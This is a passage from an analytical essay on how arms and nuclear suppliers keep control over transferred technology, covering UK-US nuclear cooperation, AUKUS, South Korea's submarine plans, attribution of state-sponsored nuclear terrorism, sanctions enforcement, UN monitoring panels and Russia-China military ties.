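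Once Britain had a hydrogen bomb, the United States had less reason to withhold nuclear secrets, because doing so could no longer keep Britain from becoming a thermonuclear power. Kroenig's study of nuclear suppliers leaves this case out, but his reasoning fits it, since most of the harm that a British arsenal could do to American influence had already happened. Britain now had something to trade, too. When weapon designers from the two countries met that August, the Americans described nine designs and the British seven. Macmillan wrote in his diary that the Americans had "thought interchange of information would be all give". According to an American report to Congress, some British advances would be useful.

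Proof of capability was not enough to secure American help. Eisenhower had wanted to change the law since 1953, and he made his promise to Macmillan two weeks before Britain's successful test. France tested a bomb in 1960 and received no comparable agreement, although the United States secretly gave it some help in the 1970s. As a side effect, the 1958 law gave other allies a reason to build a bomb first and ask for help afterwards.

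### What each side gained

American help saved Britain time and money. One British physicist estimated that the first meetings gave British scientists two years' worth of knowledge. An adapted American warhead cut the price of Britain's main hydrogen bomb from £1.2 million to £500,000, largely because it used much less fissile material. The United States also sold Britain a complete reactor for its first nuclear-powered submarine, which entered service in 1963. Between 1960 and 1979, Britain sent the United States about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium and received 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 6.7 kilograms of tritium, a hydrogen isotope used in warheads.

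Besides the plutonium, the United States gained a second group of weapon scientists who could check its work. Joe Pitt-Rashid, a senior British defence official, said this at a hearing recorded in the House of Lords International Agreements Committee's *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement* (2024). He accepted that more materials and goods flow into Britain than out of it, and said the agreement had saved "a lot of money", but could not say how much. He also described the arrangement as "premised upon" Britain's status as an independent nuclear power.

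Britain has had to keep proving that status. Under the agreement, the government that holds weapons information decides whether the other needs it, so the United States can slow the exchange without breaching the agreement. *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) describes a 1987 memo warning the British defence secretary that the exchange was "very much dependent on a US assessment of UK credibility". According to the memo, the United States had withdrawn all but basic technical support between 1963 and 1971, while Britain was not testing weapons. The dates are approximate, since Britain carried out tests in 1964 and 1965. Britain's refusal to send troops to Vietnam also cooled relations in those years, so the halt in testing may not fully explain the loss of support.

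### Polaris, Trident and the end of the expiry date

Britain builds its own warheads and missile submarines but has bought its long-range missiles from the United States since the 1960s. In 1962 the United States cancelled Skybolt, an air-launched missile that Britain had planned to buy. President John F. Kennedy agreed to sell Britain Polaris, a submarine-launched missile, and the two governments signed the sales agreement in April 1963. Britain paid an extra 5 per cent towards development costs. It also assigned the submarines to NATO, except when its supreme national interests were at stake.

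The governments extended the agreement to the newer Trident missile in 1982. *Trident Missiles* (Pollard, 2026), a British defence minister's answer to a parliamentary question, says Britain "buys title to an agreed number" of missiles from a shared stock at Kings Bay, an American naval base in Georgia. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace-research institute, has described the arrangement as a lease from a pool of 58 missiles. In practice, Britain has paid for a share of the pool but has no particular missiles of its own, and its submarines collect missiles from Georgia as needed.

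The United States cannot veto a British launch, according to UK Defence Journal's *Britain has full operational control over Trident*, but Britain relies on the United States for heavy maintenance. If the United States withdrew that support, missiles already aboard a submarine would still work, but the force would gradually decline. The United States therefore has strong control over Britain's Trident force over several years but very little during a crisis of a few days.

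Until 2024, the part of the 1958 agreement that covers nuclear materials and equipment expired unless the two governments renewed it, which in recent decades they did every ten years. An amendment signed on 25 July 2024 removed the expiry date. Pollard (2025), in *USA*, says it took effect on 14 November. The amendment also allows Britain to send naval reactor technology to the United States, although Pitt-Rashid said there were no current plans to do so. The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* stresses that the agreement still does not allow either side to transfer nuclear weapons or control over them, which Article I of the NPT forbids.

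The change ends Parliament's review of the agreement at each renewal. Pitt-Rashid described many of the amendments as housekeeping, then withdrew the word when members pressed him. Although the agreement is permanent, the United States keeps some control because it can still decide case by case what weapons information to share.

### AUKUS

AUKUS is a security partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021. Its first part, Pillar I, will give Australia nuclear-powered submarines with conventional weapons. The United States had previously shared this propulsion technology only with Britain. Australia has no nuclear weapons or nuclear power stations, so it could not prove its nuclear expertise as Britain had in 1958. It offered money, a well-placed coastline and a shared concern about China.

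The three governments set out the plan in March 2023:

- From 2027, up to four American submarines and one British submarine will operate in rotation from HMAS Stirling, a base near Perth.
- From the early 2030s, Australia will buy three American Virginia-class submarines, with an option on two more.
- Britain and Australia will each build a new class, SSN-AUKUS, from a British design that includes American technology. Britain expects its first in the late 2030s, and Australia expects its first, from a yard in Adelaide, in the early 2040s.

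Australia estimated that its nuclear-powered submarine program would cost A$268 billion to A$368 billion by the mid-2050s. That includes about US$3 billion to expand American shipyards, and much of that US$3 billion is due before Australia receives any submarine.

The AUKUS partners shared information before they agreed to share hardware. Their first agreement, in force from February 2022, covered only naval nuclear propulsion information. A second, signed in August 2024, also allows the transfer of reactors, spare parts and fuel, according to WorldECR (2024), a trade-controls journal. The Congressional Research Service's *AUKUS Nuclear Cooperation* notes that the suppliers may transfer the fuel only inside "complete, welded power units", and that an appendix sets detailed rules for protecting information, sites and staff. Australia must store the spent fuel and indemnify the suppliers against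 nuclear risks, and any partner can leave on a year's notice. Australian critics objected to the termination and indemnity clauses, but their government replied that these are standard, according to IDSA, an Indian defence institute.

American law also requires the president to certify to Congress, before the United States transfers a submarine, that the sale will not weaken the American fleet. In 2025 American yards were completing about 1.2 Virginia-class submarines a year, while the US Navy said it needed 2.33 a year to supply both itself and Australia. The United States could therefore lawfully decline to deliver the submarines even after years of Australian payments.

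The Pentagon reviewed the pact from June to December 2025 and kept it, but did not publish its findings. Elbridge Colby, who led the review, had earlier doubted that the United States could spare the submarines. In November 2026 he called the review the "best thing" for the pact, which he said involved "the eventual sale of our crown jewels", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

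The early stages of AUKUS are on time. In October 2026 the Pentagon named the USS *Colorado* as the first submarine in the rotational force (Ceder 2026, *Pentagon announces first US submarine joining Submarine Rotational Force-West*). The preliminary design review of SSN-AUKUS ended on 1 July, three months early (Langford 2026, *New nuclear sub design review finished ahead of schedule*). Britain plans to start production in 2027 (Thomas 2026, *UK confirms SSN-AUKUS will start production in 2027*).

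Whether Australia will receive its Virginia-class submarines remains disputed. Richard Marles, the Australian defence minister, says they are on track for the early 2030s (The Jakarta Post, *AUKUS on track for Australia subs in early 2030s, Marles says*, 2026). Kampmark (2026), in *The dooming of AUKUS*, sees no sign that the United States can deliver them or that Australia can pay. Progress on the submarine rotations through Perth is weak evidence for either view, because those submarines will stay under American and British command.

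### Looser export rules and Pillar II

Submarines contain thousands of controlled parts, and American companies used to need a licence for most defence exports, even to close allies. From September 2024 the United States waived this requirement for much of its defence trade with Australia and Britain. Australia estimated that the waiver would cover more than 70 per cent of the American defence exports it received that had needed a licence. Only approved companies and agencies can use the waiver, and some technologies are excluded and still need licences.

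Congress had required both allies to first have export controls comparable to American ones. Australia passed a law in 2024 that makes it a crime to share controlled technology with most foreigners without a permit, even inside Australia. The United States gave up some control over individual shipments but gained a partner that does its own policing of re-exports. Some Australian scientists feared that the law would make it harder to work with foreign colleagues.

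AUKUS's second part, Pillar II, covers artificial intelligence and autonomy, quantum technology, cyber tools, undersea systems, hypersonic missiles and electronic warfare. It has no single large purchase by which to measure progress, and its results so far are mostly trials. In April 2023 the three countries flew drones together in Britain, retrained their target-recognition models during flight and exchanged models. They later agreed to share algorithms that help patrol aircraft analyse sounds from underwater sensors. These are small models for narrow military tasks, whereas the United States has limited even allies' access to frontier models.

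### South Korea

South Korea is testing whether the United States will extend submarine cooperation beyond AUKUS. In October 2025, President Donald Trump approved South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines after a summit with President Lee Jae Myung. South Korea wants to build the submarines itself and needs American help mainly with fuel. Formal talks on carrying out the summit agreements began only in June 2026 (Park, 2026, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*).

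South Korea's arms agency approved its basic plan for nuclear-powered submarines on 6 November 2026. It hopes to launch the first submarine in the mid-2030s and put it into service later that decade. The Korea Times' *Arms review committee approves plan for nuclear-powered submarine project* (2026) says the United States has consented to reactors that use uranium enriched to below 20 per cent. However, *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (Bahk, 2026) says the two countries have not agreed on who will supply the uranium. South Korea is seeking a separate military agreement under Section 91 of the US Atomic Energy Act, and its officials cite AUKUS as the precedent.

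The choice of reactor fuel affects how a supplier can keep control. American and British naval reactors use weapons-grade uranium, which lets them run for the life of the submarine without refuelling. Uranium enriched to below 20 per cent is far less useful for a bomb, but a reactor that burns it will probably need refuelling. If South Korea used such a reactor, the United States could withhold the next load of fuel, but South Korea would have to know how to open the reactor to refuel it.

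Congress may be a bigger obstacle than the technology. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Shin Beom-chul, a former South Korean vice defence minister, told Bahk that the party's many non-proliferation advocates could add conditions. South Korea also has a lively public debate about building its own bomb, which Eliot Kang, a former American official, warned could complicate the negotiations (Lee, 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*). Britain's existing bomb helped persuade Congress to share in 1958, but talk of a South Korean one makes sharing harder because the United States still hopes to prevent it.

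### How suppliers keep control after delivery

The welded AUKUS reactors are the clearest example of a **sealed component**. Australia will not need to enrich uranium or refuel a reactor, so it has no reason to learn how. To reach the fuel, it would have to cut open a submarine, which would be hard to hide, and then process the fuel in a plant it does not have. The method is untested with states that lack nuclear weapons, because none has yet received such a reactor. Its main weakness is legal, because ordinary safeguards agreements let a state exempt nuclear material from routine inspection while it powers a submarine. Australia has promised to work out special checks with the IAEA, but a less friendly state could cite the same exception.

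**Leasing** prevents a recipient from selling or dismantling the equipment and lets the supplier ask for it back. The Soviet Union leased India a nuclear-powered submarine from 1988 to 1991, and Russia leased it another from 2012 to 2021. India returned both, but the crews kept what they had learned, and India put its own nuclear-powered submarine into service in 2016 with Russian technical help. A lease does not stop a recipient from showing the equipment to others. In 2017 Russian media reported that India had let American visitors aboard the second submarine, which India denied.

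A supplier can go further and keep physical custody of the weapons it shares. From the late 1950s, British bombers carried American nuclear bombs that American personnel guarded until release. This prevented unauthorised use, but it also stopped Britain from scattering the bombs among many airfields to protect them from a surprise attack. A 1958 agreement also required the two governments to consult before using such weapons. *A matter of joint decision* (2024), a history of that agreement, argues that the agreement shows Britain had less nuclear independence at the time than was supposed.

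A supplier of modern aircraft can **withhold the source code**, the human-readable instructions programmers need to change software. Britain threatened in 2006 to leave the American F-35 fighter programme unless it got enough access to operate the aircraft independently. It stayed after receiving assurances, but the United States later said that no partner would get the code. Buyers therefore depend on the manufacturer to add new weapons, and Britain has waited years for the F-35 to carry its Meteor missile. Israel partly escaped this limit by negotiating the right to add its own electronic systems. Withholding code from allies does not stop theft from the supplier, and hackers stole F-35 design data from American contractors in the 2000s.

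**Weaker export versions** limit what an enemy can learn from a captured weapon. The United States gave Taiwan its new Sidewinder air-to-air missile in 1958. One reportedly lodged in a Chinese fighter without exploding, and Soviet engineers copied it. They would have learned less from a simpler missile. But buyers dislike inferior weapons. Nobody bought the version of the F-16 fighter with an older engine that the United States offered around 1980, and Washington soon sold the standard model to Pakistan and others. The Soviet Union did find buyers for simplified T-72 tanks, including Iraq, whose heavy losses in 1991 damaged the tank's reputation.

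A right of **consent to re-export** can cover much more than the item originally supplied. The CIA noted in 1974 that much of Britain's sensitive nuclear and missile technology came from the United States, so Britain could not legitimately pass it on without American permission. Recipients sometimes ignore this right. CNN reported in 2019 that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had given American armoured vehicles to militias in Yemen, and that some had reached the Houthis. A state can also press an ally to stop a transfer when it has no such right. In 2000 Israel depended on American aid, so it cancelled the sale of an Israeli airborne radar to China when the United States insisted.

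Suppliers use **end-use inspections** to check whether a recipient still has what it received. American officials visit foreign bases and compare serial numbers with delivery records. These visits can deter diversion, but war makes them difficult. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that checks were overdue on more than $1 billion of the $1.7 billion in weapons for Ukraine that required the closest tracking. The inspector general did not examine whether any of the weapons had been diverted.

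Inspection is more useful when the supplier can also withhold support. After Iran-backed militias in Iraq obtained several American Abrams tanks, the manufacturer reportedly suspended maintenance of Iraq's whole tank fleet, and the Iraqi army recovered most of the missing tanks in 2018. The threat is weaker once the recipient has no support left to lose. The United States cut off parts for Iran's F-14 fighters after the 1979 revolution, but Iran kept some of them flying for more than forty years with smuggled and homemade parts.

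## How exposure and punishment deter suppliers

Retained control restrains the recipient. A supplier may also hold back because it fears what a victim will do after tracing the weapon. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, argue that this fear makes a hostile state very unlikely to secretly give terrorists a nuclear bomb. The possibility of such a transfer had helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and by 2013 some Americans were using it to argue for attacking Iran.

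### The case against a secret nuclear handoff

Attacking through a terrorist group makes sense only if it hides the sponsor, because a leader who did not fear retaliation could attack directly without trusting outsiders with the weapon. Lieber and Press therefore ask whether a sponsor could stay hidden.

Investigators would first have to identify the group. Nobody has carried out a nuclear terrorist attack, so Lieber and Press studied more than 18,000 non-nuclear attacks from 1998 to 2008 in the Global Terrorism Database, an American academic collection. The rates below come from their summary, *The Sham of All Fears* (2013), and from a critical commentary, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013).

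| Attacks | Share traced to a perpetrator |
|---|---|
| Worldwide, 0 to 4 deaths | 40% |
| Worldwide, more than 100 deaths | 73% |
| On the soil of the United States or a major ally, 10 or more deaths | 97% (36 of 37) |

The last figure, 36 out of 37, rests on few cases and is statistically compatible with a true rate as low as about 86 per cent. Worldwide, more than a quarter of the deadliest attacks remained unexplained, so the argument is much stronger when the victim is a powerful state that can pay for a long investigation. Such a victim would also get help from its rivals. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's afraid of nuclear terrorism?* (2013) points out that Iran and Pakistan both gave the United States intelligence after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because they wanted to clear themselves of suspicion.

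Once investigators have identified the group, they must identify its sponsor. A sponsor would need a skilled group that it had known for years and could trust to keep the secret indefinitely. In their Belfer Center policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, Lieber and Press write that Pakistan would not stake its future on Hezbollah, and Iran would not stake its own on Lashkar-e-Taiba, a group based in Pakistan. But intelligence services already know about old partnerships, and most groups have only one or two sponsors. Of the six states that Lieber and Press counted as sponsors of terrorist groups, only Pakistan had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one.

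That count is now out of date. Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to the UN's nuclear inspectors, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. In 2017 the United States also put North Korea back on its list of state sponsors of terrorism, partly over assassinations abroad. Three suspects is still a short list, and they work with largely different groups.

For the threat to deter, the victim must also be willing to retaliate. The chance of punishment is then a product of three chances:

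P(punishment) = P(group identified) × P(sponsor traced) × P(victim retaliates)

Suppose each of the three chances is 80 per cent. The chance of all three happening is then about 51 per cent, and an even chance of destruction should deter any leader who was already too frightened to attack directly, so the argument does not require identifying the supplier every time. However, the terrorism data are evidence only for the first chance. The second depends on the list of sponsors being short, and the third on a judgment about how governments behave after a catastrophe.

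### What the critics doubt

Some critics accept the argument but think it addresses the wrong danger. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation considers theft a much more realistic way for terrorists to get a bomb than a government deciding to give them one. The world's stock of highly enriched uranium was about 1.39 million kilograms, and a crude weapon needs so little that the theft of that amount might go unnoticed. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, finds the argument persuasive overall but notes that it assumes the material would come from a state, when it could come from an individual such as A.Q. Khan.

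This criticism is more pressing now because inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile since Israel and the United States bombed the country's nuclear sites in June 2025. Press conceded in 2013 that a rogue commander might get a bomb if Iran's government collapsed, but he and Lieber had studied only deliberate transfers.

A government might also pretend that a deliberate transfer was a theft. A reader of Lieber and Press's summary suggested that Pakistan or Iran, whose security services are partly independent, could blame a small faction and escape the worst punishment. Press answered that no Iranian leader would bet his life and his country on his enemies believing such a story.

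His answer is convincing for a nuclear attack, but the excuse has worked for lesser transfers. After Khan's confession in 2004, the United States publicly accepted that Pakistan's government had not authorised his sales, and a few months later it named Pakistan a major non-NATO ally. Khan's customers had not killed anyone with what he sold them, and Washington needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

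Past attacks may also be a poor guide to whether a nuclear attack could be traced. Terrorists often claim responsibility for a bombing, but a group protecting a nuclear sponsor would stay silent. The explosion would also destroy much of the physical evidence, and investigators can match the remaining traces to a source only if they have samples of other countries' material. Press replies that investigators mostly rely on intercepted calls, informants and tips from allies. The United States firmly identified al-Qaeda as the culprit in 2001 well before the group claimed the attacks. Leah adds that a nuclear weapon has far fewer possible sources than ordinary explosives.

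Punishment is harder to predict than identification. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute in Philadelphia, warned against relying heavily on attribution to justify retaliation and recommended a threat that left the exact response ambiguous. Lieber and Press ask sceptics to imagine Hezbollah destroying an Israeli city and Israel then sparing Iran because it was not completely sure Iran was responsible. Such restraint seems very unlikely. But a threat deters only if innocent states expect to be spared, and they may doubt this because the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 although Iraq had no part in the September 11 attacks.

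No state is known to have given terrorists a nuclear weapon, which fits Lieber and Press's theory but does not prove it. A government might refuse simply because the group could choose a different target or keep the bomb. Leah also asks why a state would give a group so much power when it could send ordinary weapons instead.

### Why the same threat does not stop missiles and drones

Fear of exposure seems to do little to deter states from arming allies and proxies. Investigators have traced Houthi missiles to Iran, and missiles fired at Ukraine to North Korea. For these weapons, the chances of being discovered and of being traced to the supplier are both close to 100 per cent, but the expected penalty is small because the punishment is mild.

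Victims have good reasons to punish suppliers only mildly. A single drone or missile with an ordinary warhead rarely kills enough people to justify a war with the country that made it, so the victim usually strikes the group that fired it. Some suppliers are also too dangerous to attack. Nobody has bombed North Korea for sending Russia shells, and Russia has struck Western weapons inside Ukraine without openly attacking the NATO countries that sent them.

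Exposure does not deter a supplier that wants its enemy to know about its help. The United States announces much of what it sends to Ukraine, and Russia and North Korea have publicly celebrated their alliance.

### Sanctions, seizures and air strikes

Governments have mainly used three methods to punish or obstruct suppliers. **Sanctions** are the most common because they put no soldiers at risk. In October 2026, the EU sanctioned North Korean and Russian targets as part of its largest package so far, which covered 1,569 people and organisations (Reddy, 2026, *EU sanctions North Korean, Russian targets for supporting DPRK weapons programs*). Later that month, eleven countries and the EU called for continued enforcement, and North Korea replied that sanctions would not work (Yonhap, 2026, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*).

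North Korea would say this whether or not it was true, so its trade is better evidence. Its recorded exports fell by about 90% between 2016 and 2018, after China and Russia had voted for much tougher UN sanctions and China had largely enforced them. A human rights group found that banned exports of coal and minerals have since rebounded through a shipping network that runs through China and Russia (AsiaOne, *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses*, 2026). Sanctions can hurt a supplier badly, but only if its main trading partners take part. They also deter a country less once it is already under most of them, because one more arms sale adds little to the penalty.

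**Interdiction at sea** deprives the supplier of little more than the cargo. Israel seized the *Karine A* in January 2002 with about 50 tonnes of weapons from Iran, and the *Francop* in November 2009 with several hundred tonnes. Iran kept sending weapons after both seizures. If a navy catches one shipment in five, the supplier has to send 1.25 shipments for each one that arrives, so its costs rise by a quarter. A government that values the recipient can tolerate that increase. A seizure has more effect when it exposes a secret programme, as the seizure of the *BBC China* exposed Libya's.

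Boarding ships is also dangerous and legally difficult. Two American commandos drowned in January 2024 while boarding a boat that carried Iranian missile parts to the Houthis. On the high seas, a navy generally needs the consent of the country where the ship is registered, unless the ship has no nationality or the UN has authorised the search. A lawful boarding does not always give the navy the right to seize the cargo. In 2002 the United States found no legal ground to keep the Scuds aboard the *So San*, because no rule barred Yemen from buying them.

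**Strikes on supply lines** destroy more but have not reliably stopped the supply either. In September 2018 Israel said it had hit more than 200 Iranian targets in Syria in under two years, many of them linked to weapons for Hezbollah. Hezbollah's arsenal still grew roughly eightfold between 2006 and 2023, to an estimated 120,000 or more rockets and missiles. The strikes probably kept some of the more accurate missiles out of Lebanon, but the land route largely closed only when Syria's government fell.

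The American and Israeli attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 were the most severe that any supplier of proxies has suffered, but Iran apparently resupplied the Houthis by air in July 2026. The wars are a poor test of deterrence because the attackers were also trying to destroy Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. The attacks may also have strengthened Iran's motive to arm the Houthis.

### The end of the UN panel on North Korea

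A state that retaliates for a nuclear attack has to convince only itself who was responsible. Sanctions need many governments to cooperate, so it matters who collects the evidence and whether other governments trust it. The UN Security Council often appoints a panel of experts to collect evidence, usually for a year at a time. Any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto each renewal.

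The UN panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea had worked since 2009. Kenyon (2026) writes in *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* that the panel's last report confirmed several Russian violations of the sanctions. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, while China abstained and the other thirteen members voted in favour. Russia was by then firing North Korean missiles at Ukraine, so it was voting on sanctions against its own arms supplier. In Kroenig's data, superpower pressure restrains suppliers that need a protector, but a protector that is buying the weapons encourages them instead.

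The veto ended the monitoring, but the sanctions remain in force. They have no expiry date, and lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. Russia voted for the sanctions and is still legally bound by them, but it now violates them.

Eleven governments set up the MSMT in October 2024 to replace the UN panel. Russia cannot veto its reports, and its members can contribute their own intelligence. Before publishing its September 2026 report on North Korean workers, the MSMT gave 35 countries notice and a chance to respond. But it has no UN mandate, and all its members are American allies or close partners. The UN panel had included Russian and Chinese experts, so its findings took longer to agree but were harder for other governments to dismiss as Western claims.

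The lapse in UN monitoring may have helped the coal trade recover, but Russia's and China's growing tolerance of North Korea probably mattered more, because a monitoring panel has no power to make ports turn away the ships it reports.

### The disputed return of UN sanctions on Iran

Between 2006 and 2010 the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran, including a ban on its arms exports. It lifted them in stages after the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. Under the "snapback" procedure in Resolution 2231, if a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block their return.

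Britain, France and Germany started the procedure on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Council failed to adopt a resolution that would have kept the sanctions lifted. A week later, Russia and China tried to extend the relief, but only four members voted in favour, with nine against and two abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The UN Secretariat treated the sanctions as back in force from 27 September.

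Russia and China say that the procedure was never validly triggered and that the Council's role in the matter ended when Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. They could not stop the Council from discussing Iran, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. They lost one such vote in March 2026 and another in June, both by 11 to 2 with two abstentions. At the June meeting, Liberia proposed that the Secretariat report on Iran temporarily, and the United States complained that two members were blocking the sanctions committee's regular report (United Nations, *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*).

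Russia and China could block the panel of experts on Iran more easily than the sanctions committee. The snapback had revived the panel, but it never had any staff because the Council appoints its members by consensus, according to *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026). On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. The committee has no fixed term, so they have no renewal to veto.

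Both countries had reasons to avoid scrutiny if American accusations are true. VOA's *It's Time to Hold Iran Accountable at the UN*, a US government editorial, accuses Russia of repeatedly acquiring short-range ballistic missiles from Iran and sending it attack helicopters in January 2026, in breach of the restored sanctions. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that an American diplomat also said members had delayed or refused the appointment of experts to the panel on Yemen. That panel had traced Houthi missiles to Iran.

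Western states therefore now regard a shipment of Iranian arms as a breach of binding UN sanctions, while Russia and China regard those sanctions as expired. After the September veto, the United States said it would focus on finding a chair for the sanctions committee and updating the list of sanctioned people and companies, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that by 1 October the United States was also pushing for a new multinational body to monitor the sanctions. Such a body could publish evidence against Iran's suppliers and customers but could not make Russia or China act on it.

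## China and Russia as wary technology partners

Russia and China cooperate at the UN, where both vetoed the renewal of the expert panel on Iran in September 2026, but they are more guarded about sharing technology. Both are rivals of the United States, and they share a border of more than 4,000 kilometres. The Soviet Union helped China towards a nuclear bomb but stopped halfway through the work. Today China is the richer partner, and Russia depends on Chinese goods to fight in Ukraine.

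### Soviet nuclear help and its end

Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, use Chinese and Russian archives to argue that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave China nuclear help mainly to repay Mao Zedong for political support. Historians had usually explained the help by ideology and the strength of the alliance. In 1954, while Khrushchev was still competing to succeed Stalin, he agreed to help China only with peaceful nuclear research. Mao helped him through the crises in Poland and Hungary in 1956. In June 1957 Khrushchev defeated rivals in his own party and quickly sent a colleague to ask for Mao's backing, which Mao gave. That October the Soviet Union agreed to help China build a complete nuclear weapons industry and promised it a teaching model of an atomic bomb, with blueprints.

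Even at its most generous, the Soviet Union withheld its newest technology from China. The R-2 missiles it sent in December 1957 were an improved version of Germany's wartime V-2, and Soviet forces had already retired them. Soviet scientists were allowed to explain only a bomb design from 1951, and each could discuss only the part he had worked on. Nie Rongzhen, who directed China's weapons programme, concluded that the Soviet Union wanted to stay well ahead of China.

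Khrushchev feared that Mao would drag him into a war with the United States. In November 1957 Mao told a conference of communist parties that if a nuclear war killed half of humanity, the other half would survive and the world would become socialist. In August 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan, without consulting Moscow, and Khrushchev then felt obliged to publicly promise China nuclear protection. China also took months to give the Soviets the American Sidewinder missile it had recovered that year, and the missile arrived without a key part of its infrared sensor.

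Chinese leaders feared Soviet control. In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed a joint submarine fleet and a joint radio station in China for communicating with submarines, and Mao saw both as threats to Chinese sovereignty. The Soviet Union was also negotiating a nuclear test ban with the United States and Britain that could have left China without a tested bomb.

The teaching model never reached China. Soviet officials asked China to build a secure storeroom, then rejected it and demanded stricter security. According to a later Russian account, the model sat in guarded railway wagons for about half a year. Khrushchev's government finally refused to send the model, explaining in the *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959) that Western governments might wreck the test-ban talks if they learned of the transfer. The Soviet leaders suggested deciding again in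 about two years and promised that Soviet experts would meanwhile help China produce material for a bomb.

Shen and Xia think the shelling of Jinmen influenced Khrushchev more than the test-ban talks did. In April 1958 he still promised to deliver the model atomic bomb quickly, so he changed his mind after that. But the talks also began in the second half of 1958, so the timing alone cannot show which mattered more.

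The refusal to hand over the model bomb was at first only a warning. In February 1959, when Khrushchev was already delaying the bomb, the Soviet Union still agreed to sell China naval vessels and missiles. After further quarrels it withdrew its nuclear experts, and the last of them left in August 1960, taking important blueprints with them. Only nine of the 30 nuclear projects it had promised were complete. A Soviet diplomat in Beijing later called the refusal a blunder, because it came too late to stop the Chinese bomb and Moscow lost its influence over the programme. Kroenig's theory fits the refusal better than the original help, since the Soviet Union was strong enough to invade China.

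### What Russia supplies now

Russia became China's main arms supplier after the Cold War. *How Deep Are China-Russia Military Ties?*, by Hart, Lin and colleagues, counts Chinese orders for about 270 Russian fighters between 1990 and 2005, costing $10 billion to $11 billion. After 2011, China still bought about 67 per cent of its imported arms from Russia, but it imported far fewer arms than before.

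China's need for Russian engines lasted longest, and they made up about a third of its arms imports between 2016 and 2025. By 2025, however, Russia was still delivering only one engine order, from 2015, and China was replacing those engines with its own. China bought Russia's S-400 air-defence system in 2014. *Limits to the No-Limits Partnership* (Hamilton and Stent, 2026), a study funded by US European Command, reports that China has shown no interest in the newer S-500.

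Help with missile warning would be more sensitive. A warning system uses satellites and radars to detect an attack early enough for a state to launch its own missiles before the enemy's arrive. Vladimir Putin announced in 2019 that Russia was helping China build one, and Russian state media reported progress in 2020. The Diplomat (2025) found no later confirmation, and Hamilton and Stent found no evidence of advanced cooperation. In 2020 the two countries also announced a joint design for a non-nuclear submarine, but few details have emerged.

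The most detailed evidence of recent Russian help comes from about 800 pages of contracts and related papers that an anonymous group of hackers, Black Moon, obtained. RUSI's *How Russia is Helping China Prepare to Seize Taiwan* describes a 2023 agreement to equip and train a Chinese airborne battalion. Russia would supply:

- 37 light assault vehicles, 11 anti-tank guns on tracks and 11 armoured personnel carriers, all of which aircraft can drop by parachute
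- parachutes that can carry special forces and their equipment 30 to 80 kilometres from the aircraft
- training for the battalion, first in Russia and then in China
- technical documents for a repair centre in China, which would also help China make similar equipment

China already has comparable vehicles, and its paratroopers, unlike Russia's, have not fought recently, so RUSI thinks the training is worth more to China than the hardware. The contracts also require Russia to fit the vehicles with Chinese communications equipment, partly because it is better than Russia's.

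RUSI verified some details independently but warned that someone could have altered or removed parts of the papers. The Bangladeshi news agency UNB adds that the papers do not prove China paid for or received anything. Raynus, Yacht and colleagues (2025) at the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) describe another Black Moon leak in *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update, August 25, 2025*. In that leak, a June 2024 contract commits Russia to help China develop "Sword", an automated command system for amphibious landings, and to train 60 Chinese specialists. ISW could not verify the leak. Both sets of documents came from the same hackers, so neither confirms the other.

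### What China supplies now

Chinese companies sell Russia civilian goods that arms factories also need, though China does not openly sell it weapons. Western governments list 50 such items that they most want to deny Russia. Hamilton and Stent put China's exports of these items to Russia at nearly $18 billion since the 2022 invasion, or more than 85 per cent of Russia's imports in those categories. China also supplied about 62 per cent of Russia's imported computer-controlled machine tools between 2023 and early 2024, according to Hart and colleagues.

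Some of the growth figures are less impressive than they look. Hamilton and Stent report that China's exports of chip-making equipment to Russia in 2024 and 2025 were more than 550 times those of 2021. The multiple is so large mainly because China had sold Russia almost none before.

Chinese drone parts are particularly useful to Russia. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals data on new Russian recon drone* describes a drone made entirely from them. Nearly half the parts came from CUAV Technology, which had announced in October 2022 that it would restrict sales to Russia and Ukraine to prevent military use. The parts may have reached Russia through resellers, so this does not prove that the company or the Chinese government sent them.

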